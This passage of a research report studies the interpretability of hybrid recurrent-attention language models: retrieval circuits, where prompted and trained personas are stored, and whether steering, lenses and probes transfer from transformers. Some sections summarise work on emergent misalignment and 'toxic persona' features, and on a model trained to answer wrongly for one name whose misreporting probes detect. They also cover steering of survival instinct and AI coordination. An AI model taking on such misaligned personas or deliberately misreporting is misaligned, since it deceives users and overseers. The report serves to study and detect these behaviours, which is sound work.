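To find where retrieval happens, they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and checked which dictionary value it preferred. It did no better than chance until they included layer 19 (counting from zero), an attention layer they call the reader. They then grouped the recurrent layers into eight blocks, each a run of consecutive layers between attention layers, and found that two of the blocks had special roles.

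The first block, Encode, is essential but does not determine the answer. Accuracy fell to 0.01 without it, but replacing the whole block with a linear map applied to each token separately restored accuracy to 1.00. For this task, the block therefore does not need to carry anything from one token to another. It seems to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use. The linear map made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the block also has other functions.

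The Address block consists of the three recurrent layers just before the reader. Zeng and colleagues tested it in two ways:

- In the removal test, they set the block's recurrent output to zero at every token. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, but the share of the reader's attention on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.
- In the transplant test, they took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and copied the block's output at the last token from one to the other. In 0.99 of cases, the model answered the question from the other prompt. No other block had any effect.

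Across three wordings of the prompt, the transplant redirected 0.97 to 0.99 of answers, and accuracy after removal was 1.00, 1.00 and 0.76.

The Address block acts mainly on the reader's query. For an attention head with query q and keys kᵢ and kⱼ, the weights on two entries satisfy:

log(aᵢ / aⱼ) = q · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of the query vector. A head could miss the correct entry because its query changed or because the keys did. Zeng and colleagues ran the model with and without the Address block, then combined the query from one run with the keys from the other. In the intact run, the correct entry typically received about 230 times as much attention as another entry. With the query from the run without the block, that ratio fell to about 4, and the reader chose the correct entry on only about half of the prompts. With the keys from that run, the ratio was still about 120,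 and the reader always chose correctly.

### Why removal and transplant disagree

Removing the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B did not hurt accuracy because two later attention layers can also retrieve the answer, and the recurrent blocks before them carry a weaker signal about which key the question names.

Suppose the Address block adds 10 units of evidence for "mango" and the later blocks add 2. Removing the Address block leaves 2 for "mango" and nothing for any other key, so the model still answers correctly. Replacing the block's output with its output from a question about "cherry" gives 10 for "cherry" and 2 for "mango", so the answer changes. A component can therefore determine the answer even when the model answers correctly without it.

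The amount of redundancy differs between models. The table gives averages over the three prompt wordings.

| Model | Accuracy without the Address blocks | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The four smaller models have one Address block each. The 27B model has five, and removing all of them does not impair it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B does not follow the trend, possibly because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

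A transplant can also miss a component when the model has redundant ones. Granite4.0-7B retrieves the answer at two attention layers, each with its own Address block. Transplanting the first block redirected retrieval at the first layer but changed the final answer in only 3% to 6% of cases, whereas transplanting both blocks changed it in 90% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues tried single layers in two Qwen models and found that no layer of the Address block could redirect an answer alone, so testing only one layer at a time would have missed the block.

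### The state behind the query

Zeng and colleagues also transplanted the recurrent state. They ran two prompts up to the token before the last, copied the state of the three Address layers from the first to the second, and let the model process the second prompt's own final token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the state of the first block or the block just before the Address block had no effect, and neither did copying the input the Address block received at the final token.

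The Address block's recurrent state carries the target of the lookup, but only over a short distance, because the partly written reply names the key just before the final token. The result is good evidence that a recurrent state can direct attention, but not that it can do so over a long conversation.

It also suggests how the recurrent layers helped retrieval in split-prefill when a model had only its KV cache. They could build the query from the question, even though their state no longer contained the dictionary.

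The same computation seems to exist in separately trained model families. Zeng and colleagues replaced both Address blocks of Granite4.0-7B with the one from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations and leaving both models' weights unchanged. Accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.00 with no replacement. A fitted linear map on its own reached only 0.14, and the Qwen block with its recurrent output switched off reached 0.18, which suggests that the fitting did not create the match. The same replacement gave 0.92 in the smaller pair of models.

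The reverse was less successful. With Granite's two Address blocks in place of its own, Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.46, not much better than the 0.35 it managed with no block at all. (To keep later readers from helping, Zeng and colleagues measured this right after layer 19, where the intact model scores 0.75.)

### The ball, Alice and the garden

In Zeng and colleagues' task, the question contains the key. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions where the model has to infer the key. For example, if a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first identify "Alice" as the owner and then use that name to find the garden.

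To see what the model carries between the two steps, Kale and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another:

1. The first story asks where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, and line 14 places Alice in the office.
2. The second story asks where a pen is, and the right answer is the bedroom. Here Alice is in the garden, line 14 places Bob in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall.
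3. The researchers replace the second story's vector at one layer with the first story's vector from the same layer, then let the model finish.

Each account of what the vector carries favours a different place.

| What the copied vector carries | Place that gains |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The key "Alice" | Garden |
| A pointer to line 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall, no more than the others |

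The strength of the key is κ = Δℓ(garden) − Δℓ(hall), where Δℓ is the change in the model's score for a place. Subtracting the change for the hall removes any effect of the copying that is the same for every place.

In Nemotron-H, κ grew until the input of the last attention layer, layer 40. After that layer, κ fell sharply and the score for the office jumped. Kale and colleagues found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested, both hybrids and transformers. The key was strongest just before the layer that did most to turn it into an answer. Only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens in Nemotron-H are attention layers, but they accounted for 95% of the conversion on the main task.

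Kale and colleagues then tested whether recurrent layers bring the key to attention. In a run about Alice, they replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs from a matched run about Bob. In all four hybrids tested, this weakened the lookup for Alice and created part of a lookup for Bob. The effect on Bob's lookup was less specific to the selected layers. Replacing the outputs of comparison layers left Alice's lookup nearly intact but also created some of Bob's, almost as much in Nemotron-H.

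Eight attention heads were enough to reproduce nearly all of the copied key's effect in Nemotron-H and 69% to 75% of it in a Granite model. When the researchers held all the heads in that layer at their normal outputs, the effect disappeared in both models. They call this a handoff, in which recurrent layers carry the key and attention uses it.

After the handoff, a probe could still read "Alice" from the residual stream in all twelve models. But in the hybrids where no attention layer followed, the name no longer had a usable effect on the answer. A probe for a persona could likewise succeed at a layer after the persona has had its effect on the output.

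### Retrieval from the recurrent state

A few recurrent layers come after the last attention layer in these hybrids, and some of them can look up facts by themselves. Writing out the Mamba-2 update over all earlier tokens shows how. Leaving aside the direct connection from input to output, the layer's reading at token t is:

oₜ = Σₛ (aₛ₊₁ ⋯ aₜ) Δₛ (kₛ · qₜ) vₛ, summed over s ≤ t

As in attention, each earlier value vₛ gets more weight when its key matches the current query. But the forget gates reduce the weight of older values, and there is no softmax to concentrate the weight on the best match.

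Kale and colleagues tested these last recurrent layers by replacing their memory with one from another prompt while the model answered the question about Alice's ball. The right answer was the garden. The other prompt had two versions, the first with Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the second with their places swapped. Switching from the first version to the second raised the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden" by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where it appeared in all 200 stories.

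An effect of this size rarely changes the answer. If attention gives the garden a 4-logit lead, the odds in its favour are about 55 to 1, and dividing them by 2.7 still leaves about 20 to 1. When the researchers removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which the model's first choice was the place in the swapped memory rose by 22 percentage points for Nemotron-H, but by only 1 to 11 points for the other three hybrids.

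This is compatible with the zero scores in earlier experiments, which scored only the models' written text and so could not detect a shift in the odds that left the text unchanged. Two of Michalak and Abreu's three models were also RecurrentGemma models, which are poor candidates for retrieval by matching a query to stored keys. Their recurrent state stores no keys and is a vector that the model updates number by number. Kale and colleagues found no such retrieval in three hybrids, including RecurrentGemma-9B.

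The ability is not predictable from the architecture. Nvidia's Nano-12B-v2 did not show it, but Nano-9B-v2, which Nvidia made by pruning and retraining the 12B model, did. Nemotron-H could retrieve places this way but not numbers. The stories were artificial lists of facts, so it is unclear how much this retrieval matters in ordinary text.

### Removal as evidence about dispositions

Removing a layer may not show whether that layer sets the persona. If the persona survives, other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. If it disappears, the layer may have been performing a basic function that every behaviour needs.

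Ablations by Borobia and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret the second outcome. They compared removing all layers of one kind from Qwen3.5-0.8B with removing the same number of randomly chosen layers. Averaged over five benchmarks, the kind of layer removed made almost no difference. The model scored 0.202 without its 18 recurrent layers and 0.199 without 18 random ones, and it scored 0.210 without its 6 attention layers and 0.206 without 6 random ones.

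Perplexity did differ between the conditions, but mostly because of one layer. In one of five trials with 6 random layers removed, the removed layers included layer 0, and perplexity rose to 204,370. In the other four trials it averaged 350, lower than the 625 for removing all the attention layers. Zeng and colleagues found that removing layer 0 alone also eliminates retrieval in the 0.8B model. Removing it would surely eliminate a persona along with everything else, but this would not mean that layer 0 stores the persona.

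Using both tests narrows down the possible roles.

| After removal | After transplant | Likely role | Example in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fails | No change | Basic processing that the behaviour needs | Encode block |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour switches | Determines the outcome, with backups | Address block in Qwen3.5-9B |
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour switches | Determines the outcome, without backups | Address block in Granite4.0-1B |
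| Behaviour survives | No change | Not involved, or a backup itself | Blocks after the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B |

The first-layer Mamba head in Hymba, whose removal did the most damage to in-context learning, could belong in the first row. Refusal at Zamba2's attention output seems to fit the second row better, because removing the refusal direction there had little effect but strengthening it caused refusals. Strengthening is weaker evidence than a transplant because researchers choose the strength and may exceed anything the layer normally produces, whereas a transplant uses activity that the same model produced on another prompt.

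### Control, or a choice of what to look up

In the dictionary task, the recurrent state controls the answer by determining which entry attention reads, but the word itself comes from the KV cache. A recurrent state that appears to control a persona might work the same way, by directing attention to the persona's description.

The state-swap results count against this explanation for answer language. The Qwen models answered in German when they had a recurrent state from a German context and a French instruction in the KV cache. If that state had held only a pointer to "the language instruction", attention would have retrieved the French instruction and the models would have answered in French. The recurrent state must therefore have held the choice of German itself.

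Persona is less clear because the only evidence comes from split-prefill. The Qwen results again suggest that the recurrent state carries some of the content. The larger Falcon-H1 models score low with either memory alone, which would be expected if the state held a pointer and the cache held the description, but general damage could also explain the low scores.

A modified version of Kale and colleagues' crossed design could settle whether recall and control divide cleanly between the layers. Researchers would give the model two contexts. The first would describe character A as a pirate and character B as a wizard, with an instruction to play A. The second would describe A as a surfer and B as a vampire, with an instruction to play B. Researchers would then combine the recurrent state from the first context with the KV cache from the second and ask the model an ordinary question.

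| Persona in the answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Pirate | The recurrent state carries the persona |
| Surfer | The state carries the label "A", and attention looks up the description |
| Vampire | The KV cache determines the persona |
| Wizard | The state holds traces of both characters without a clear choice |

If the model answered as a surfer, editing the recurrent state could switch its persona between characters that the context already describes, but could not introduce a new one.

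## Whether trained dispositions sit where prompted ones do

The split-prefill and state-swap experiments all concern instructions in a prompt. Clearing both memories would erase a prompted disposition but might leave a trained one intact, because the weights can produce it again at every token.

The recurrent state could still play a part in a trained disposition. Suppose fine-tuning a model to answer in French makes a recurrent layer write a small amount w into the same entry of its state at every token, with a forget gate of 0.99 and no erasure. The entry builds up towards w/(1 − 0.99), or 100w, and reaches half that value in 69 tokens. A probe would find a clear trace of French in the state, and wiping the state might weaken the French for a few dozen tokens. But the disposition would be stored in the weights, which would build the entry up again after the wipe.

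### One direction for prompted and trained personas

In transformers, prompted and trained personas seem to use some of the same directions in the activations. Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

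In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training of this kind. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few of 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They steered the model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen after fine-tuning, and selected ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

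*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open transformers. In Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most effective fine-tuning run. In the other three models, randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. However, the features that fine-tuning had changed most were not reliably the best for steering, so a direction that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily the one that training used.

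The extent of emergent misalignment is also disputed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Runjin Chen and colleagues obtained persona vectors by prompting a model to show or suppress a trait, then found that the same vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning (summarised in Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). So a direction found by prompting can also describe what training did, but this doesn't settle where either disposition is stored.

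### Persona vectors early in pretraining

These directions may exist long before anyone fine-tunes the model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 saved versions of the transformer OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers had the model continue a story about a character named Alex who was, for example, intent on causing harm.

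Persona vectors extracted after just 0.22% of pretraining already worked. Vectors from early versions could still steer the finished, instruction-tuned model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end.

Later training mostly changed how readily the model expressed the traits. The effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy fell mainly during preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors extracted before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its instruction-tuned version.

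### Gateway features and what an adapter can do

Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors act as gateway features, single directions that determine which of the many computations already in the weights the model uses. Some models that become misaligned after training on insecure code say they would invite Hitler to dinner, which the code could hardly have taught them. The weights must therefore already contain ways of producing such answers, they argue, and fine-tuning makes them accessible. They cite findings that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as expected if the direction selects computations that happen in later layers.

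They also point out that fine-tuning can be equivalent to steering. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune cheaply, freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. This correction is an adapter. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer then computes:

y = Wx + BAx

Suppose every input x contains the same component m, and A responds only to m. Then BAx has the same value b at every token. If b points along a persona vector, the adapter steers the model permanently.

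Such an adapter could be placed at the output of an attention layer, a recurrent layer or an MLP, and later layers would receive the same b. Where a trained disposition is stored may therefore depend more on which weights the developers chose to train, or on chance during training, than on any difference in the roles of recurrent and attention layers.

Memory can still carry a persona in such a model. Beckmann and Butlin tested this in Qwen 3 32B, a transformer, using a conversation that had led the model to claim it was conscious. They edited the KV cache at layers 32 to 47, only at the tokens of the model's own replies, pushing the entries about 15% towards its usual assistant persona. Asked ten times who it was, the model always answered "ghost in the machine" before the edit and "language model" after it. Because the edit itself pushed towards the assistant persona, the result does not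 show whether the trained persona would have returned by itself.

In another small experiment, the model was kept close to its assistant persona while it wrote, but not while it read the user's messages. Its activations on the user's text were nearly the same as in the conversation without this intervention. The persona therefore seems to be inactive while the model reads. A transformer can recover the persona afterwards by attending to its own earlier replies, but a recurrent state would have to preserve it through every token of the user's message.

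### Where training has to act

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tried to trace a trained disposition to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a transformer, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the original model in the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

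They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, which read the same text alongside it.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter for the misbehaviour, although the test used only nine prompts. But the result does not show that the disposition is stored in their weights, because the original model's heads also received inputs from that model's lower layers. The replacement therefore removed any misaligned signal that lower layers had passed to these heads. Restoring only the heads' weights would have left that signal in place.

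Attention is not necessary for a trained persona. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained unsafe and sycophantic personas into four transformers and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. They measured how often each persona appeared in the domain of the training data and in other domains. Across models and training settings, the two rates were related by:

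Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_training)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and the slope b measures how readily the persona spreads. For each pair of domains, the five models lay close to a single line, though OLMo-3 sometimes fell further from it.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If both rates of unsafe advice started at 50%, raising the medical rate to 84% would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 74% with the first three layers trained and 64% with the last three. Training the last layers gave a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. For sycophancy, the depth of the trained layers made little difference.

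A small set of layers at either end of the model can therefore learn a persona, but where training acts can affect how far the persona spreads. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering produced the unsafe persona best in the middle layers, so the best place to steer need not be where training has to act. Falcon Mamba's blocks contain gates and linear maps as well as the recurrence, so its results do not separate the effects of the recurrence from those of processing individual tokens.

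### A trained starting state

State tuning, which trains only the recurrent state's starting value, as Young did, falls between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. For a matrix-valued state, *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (2025) gives the number of trained values as L·d², where L is the number of layers and d is their width. Users can store several tuned states and switch between them, but they can use only one at a time, whereas they can use several LoRA adapters at once. *State Tuning* (2025) applied the method to RWKV-7.

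Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, show how closely this resembles prompting. In a simple state-space layer with a fixed decay matrix A, adding trained tokens before a text changes the state at token t to:

ĥₜ = hₜ + Aᵗ h_prefix

In a recurrent layer, the added tokens affect later text only through h_prefix, the state they leave behind. Training the starting state directly can therefore do anything the trained tokens could do in that layer. In a hybrid, the tokens would also leave entries in the KV cache.

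The factor Aᵗ usually shrinks as the text gets longer. Kang and colleagues avoid this by adding a trained vector h′ to the state each time the layer reads from it:

ŷₜ = yₜ + Cₜ h′

The offset keeps its full strength throughout the text, unlike a starting state. It behaves like a disposition in the weights because the layer applies it again at every token and never stores it in the running state.

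On Mamba, the offset scored higher than a trained starting state, with 57.4% against 51.8% at turning questions into database queries and 78.5 against 77.4 on a set of language tasks. LoRA scored 56.3% and 78.3 on the same tests. Young found a similar gap in the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B, where the offset raised the programming score by 27.1 percentage points and the starting state raised it by 23.5. The starting state achieved most of the offset's gain even though its influence fades.

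Young also compared the starting state with LoRA. On Qwen3.5-4B, adapters on the attention layers alone raised the score by 12.7 points. Enlarging the adapters until they had as many trained values as the state lowered the score by 15.5 points on average, probably because they overfitted the 48 or so examples. On Falcon-H1-7B, where the adapters covered attention and part of the Mamba component, LoRA and the starting state performed about equally well.

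Training only the first eight of Qwen3.5-4B's 24 recurrent layers gave a gain of 23.8 points in a single run, about the same as training all of them (22.6). Training only the last eight gave 13.1. These results may be compatible with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that prompted dispositions need the states of the upper layers, because a changed state in a low layer can influence the states above it while the model reads the prompt. The information may have reached the upper layers by the time the reply begins.

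These results show that a starting state can change a model's behaviour substantially, but most of the experiments trained tasks rather than traits. Young notes that Lina-Speech, a 2024 system, clones a speaker's voice by training the starting state of gated linear attention layers. This may be the closest case to a persona, because a voice also has to affect all the output that follows.

### Adapters on attention, recurrent and MLP weights

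In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) placed adapters on different parts of two small hybrid models. They trained each version on 2,000 examples of school mathematics, computer code or general conversation. The table shows the share of mathematics problems the models solved after training on mathematics.

| Adapters on | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
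| Nothing (original model) | 29.7% | 38.3% |
| Attention | 39.8% | 55.5% |
| MLPs | 38.3% | 50.8% |
| Recurrent layers | 14.8% | 46.9% |
| Attention and MLPs | 14.8% | 49.2% |
| Recurrent layers and MLPs | 20.3% | 50.8% |
| All three | 37.5% | 50.4% |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that training the recurrent layers is safe in parallel hybrids but harmful in sequential ones, where any disturbance passes to everything downstream. The Qwen column does not fit this explanation well. Training attention and the MLPs without the recurrent layers was just as harmful, and training all three helped.

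Each figure comes from one training run and at most 256 problems. Borobia and colleagues argue that the effects are too large to be due to chance, but results for Young's larger adapters on Qwen3.5-4B had a standard deviation of 17 to 19 points between runs. Young used far fewer examples, so the experiments are not directly comparable, but repeated runs are still needed.

*Auto-Features* (2026) did not find the harm when it trained Qwen3.5-4B to pick out car features in text. The model scored 64.54% with adapters on every kind of layer and 64.49% without those on the recurrent layers. Both versions had adapters on all the MLPs, which may have been enough for the task.

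The conversation data comes closest to training a disposition, since it could change a model's manner. But Borobia and colleagues tested these models only on knowledge, reasoning and code, so their results do not show which placement best taught a conversational style. Placement experiments in general also show only which weights can learn something when the others are frozen. If a developer trains every layer, the disposition may end up somewhere else.

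### Locating a trained disposition in a hybrid

No published study seems to have identified which components of a hybrid model store a trained disposition, or to have trained trait adapters on Qwen3.5 for this purpose. Bosco and Srinivasan's work on refusal in Zamba2 comes closest, but they changed activations rather than weights.

Researchers could train Qwen3.5-4B to answer English questions in French without being instructed to in the prompt, using adapters on its recurrent layers, attention layers and MLPs. They could then restore the original weights in one of these three component types at a time. They could also install the tuned weights for each type alone in the original model.

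Suppose the tuned model answers in French 80% of the time and the original 2%. If restoring the tuned model's recurrent weights to their original values lowers its rate to 30%, the disposition depends on the changes to those weights. If copying only the tuned recurrent weights into the original model raises its rate to just 10%, they cannot produce the full disposition without the other changes. The odd result for attention and MLPs in Borobia and colleagues' table is a reason to test pairs of components as well.

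Because there are three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, a fair comparison would also restore random sets of weights that account for an equal share of the total change. Repeating the training several times would show whether the disposition ends up in the same place each time. Replacing outputs, as Haseeb and Tahir did, would help identify components that relay a signal from elsewhere, which restoring weights alone cannot do. If French survives when a component gets its original weights back but disappears when its outputs come from the original model, the component is probably relaying such a signal.

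Swapping states between the tuned and original models would then test the role of the running memory. Both models would read the same neutral conversation. It would include a reply in English that neither model had written, because a persona may be inactive while a model reads the user's words. The researchers would save both memories from each model and combine them as follows.

| Weights used for the answer | KV cache from | Recurrent state from | What French in the first words would suggest |
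|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tuned model | Original model | The KV cache relays the disposition |
| Original | Original model | Tuned model | The recurrent state relays it |
| Tuned | Original model | Original model | The weights produce it afresh |

More than one row could produce French. In the last row, timing would help separate a direct effect of the weights from one that builds up in the state. A constant vector like b would act at once, while a disposition that had to accumulate in the state would appear gradually, over about 69 tokens in the example with a gate of 0.99. The researchers would have to vary the length of the question to see this difference, because the tuned weights would start refilling the state as soon as the model began to read the question.

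Mixing memories from two models could also cause damage because, as Beckmann and Butlin stress, keys and values are meaningful only to the model that computed them. A lightly tuned model should remain mostly compatible with its original, but the researchers could check this by repeating the swaps with a model trained on the same questions but with English answers.

The last test would repeat the memory swaps in the original model with a prompt that asks for French. If the prompted French followed the recurrent state, but the trained model still wrote French when both its memories came from the original model, then resetting the recurrent state could remove French that came from a prompt but not French that came from training.

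## Whether tools built for transformers carry over

Most tools for finding a disposition inside a language model were developed on transformers. Many of them work on the residual stream, which recurrent and hybrid models also have, so they run on those models without changes. Tools that work on attention weights need a substitute in recurrent layers, which have no attention weights. Neither group of tools examines the recurrent state directly, although the state-swap experiments suggest that this state carries much of a model's prompted tendency to answer in a particular language.

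### Steering vectors

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention layers. The first was the steering vector, for which they used two-choice questions about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, willingness to be corrected, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They computed each vector from the activations at the answer letter.

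The fairest comparison is between Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer with the same pretraining data and chat fine-tuning. Mamba responded somewhat less to steering on many of the behaviours. The largest change in the probability of the steered answer was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in Mamba, but it hardly changed sycophancy in BTLM either, so recurrence is probably not the reason.

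Among the larger models, RWKV-5 7B responded less to steering than Llama-2-7B-chat on sycophancy and refusal. The two models differed in training as well as architecture, because Meta had trained Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Paulo and colleagues also report the best layer for each steering strength, which favours Llama because its response varied erratically between layers, while RWKV's was more consistent.

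Paulo and colleagues estimated their vectors in the residual stream and found only a weak effect on refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan later changed refusal strongly in Falcon-Mamba with directions estimated at the write site, which makes the earlier result look less like a fundamental limit.

Paulo and colleagues also applied the difference-of-means method to the recurrent state. Adding the vector to the state changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering the residual stream alone, although the combination was slightly weaker for survival instinct in Mamba. The two effects were not additive, probably because a recurrent layer computes what it writes into its state from the residual stream, so steering the residual stream already changes the state.

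Their demonstrations of state steering are closer to the dispositions this report covers. They asked RWKV-5 to tell a story about dogs, took the difference between its states after "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state once, just before the reply. The model told the story in French. In a transformer, researchers usually add a steering vector at every token. A vector for text-message style produced a chatty message at normal strength and only "U ok?" at double strength.

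These are selected examples without success rates, and after the first French sentence, the text itself would make more French likely. Still, the examples showed in 2024 that a recurrent state can set the answer language, two years before Afendulev and colleagues found the same in hybrids.

### Lenses

A lens turns an activation from the middle of a model into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the model's last step to a vector from a lower layer, as if the layers in between added nothing:

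LogitLens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

Here norm is the final rescaling step and W is the matrix that converts a vector into a score for each token. The tuned lens first applies a linear correction, which researchers train separately for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗ hₗ + bₗ)

The logit lens and the tuned lens both rely on each layer adding its output to a running sum. Mamba and RWKV layers do this, but Kimi K3's Attention Residuals depart from it. Paulo and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV models and improved steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. The logit lens was poor in Mamba's early layers because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, which is unrelated to recurrence. An early vector therefore decodes to the token that the model has just read.

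*MicroLens* (2026) describes a newer variant, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the trained correction with the average derivative of the top-layer vector with respect to the lower one, estimated once on web text. *MicroLens* also notes that researchers have used lenses to argue that multilingual models pass through English before answering in another language. So if a lens showed English in the middle layers, that would not mean the model had lost an instruction to write in German.

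*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extended the Jacobian lens to the recurrent state. In all six families of tests on Mamba-2, a lens on the state alone revealed intermediate concepts better than the residual-stream lenses did. Editing the state and the residual stream together also gave strong control over what the models reported, raising success from 114 to 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and from 130 to all 621 trials on Nemotron. But on Mamba-3, changing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and changing both produced it in none. As in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, two interventions that seem to push towards the same answer can interfere with each other.

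These tests concern concepts that a model can name. The experiments on answer language showed that a model can name an instruction without obeying it, so a lens could detect "German" in a memory that has little effect on the language of the reply.

### Probes

The third test by Paulo and colleagues involves a trained disposition. They fine-tuned versions of Mamba-2.8B and BTLM on eleven tasks to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correct ones when it contained "Alice". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could find the correct answer to hard questions with Bob.

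The probes worked about as well on Mamba as on the transformer, BTLM. A difference-of-means probe averaged an AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. On hard addition problems with Bob, Mamba's own answers scored 0.31, worse than chance because it had learned to answer wrongly, while the probe scored 0.73. The probe did no better than chance on modular arithmetic, but the model itself scored only 0.59 on that task even with Alice.

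To detect the misreporting itself, they collected the probe outputs from all layers into a vector x and measured how far it lay from the values typical of easy Alice questions:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a question's probe outputs are from the mean μ for the Alice questions. It uses the covariance matrix Σ for those questions to give more weight to deviations in directions where the outputs normally vary little. With the difference-of-means probes, this distance separated Bob from Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.82 in Mamba and 0.85 in BTLM. The activity of a trained disposition could therefore be detected in the residual stream of Mamba, which has no attention, although the experiment did not show which weights produced it.

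More recent work confirms that ordinary probes can be run on current hybrids. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do et al., 2026) tested 21 models, including Qwen3.5-2B, Falcon-H1-1.5B and Nemotron-H-8B. The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt and predicted where in the context the answer was. The answer could be at any of 11 positions in a list of key-value pairs in one task (chance accuracy 9.1%), and any of seven positions in a set of documents in the other (14.3%).

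| Models | Key-value pairs, best layer | Key-value pairs, last layer | Documents, best layer | Documents, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 78.3% | 68.2% | 40.9% |
| Recurrent models | 65.0% | 49.5% | 43.1% | 28.9% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 40.4% |

The recurrent models seem to have scored lower because they kept a weaker record of the middle of the context, and probably not because probes work badly on them. The same kind of probe was over 90% accurate on these models when the answer was at the end of the context. Accuracy fell to 40.7% for key-value pairs in the middle, compared with 88.2% in transformers and 98.2% in hybrids.

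In every model and on both tasks, accuracy peaked before the last layer, usually between one third and two thirds of the way up. A researcher who probed only the last layer for a persona could easily underestimate how much the model represents. The best layer for a persona may be different, though, because the position of an answer is not a disposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features from the activations. OpenAI's researchers used one to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

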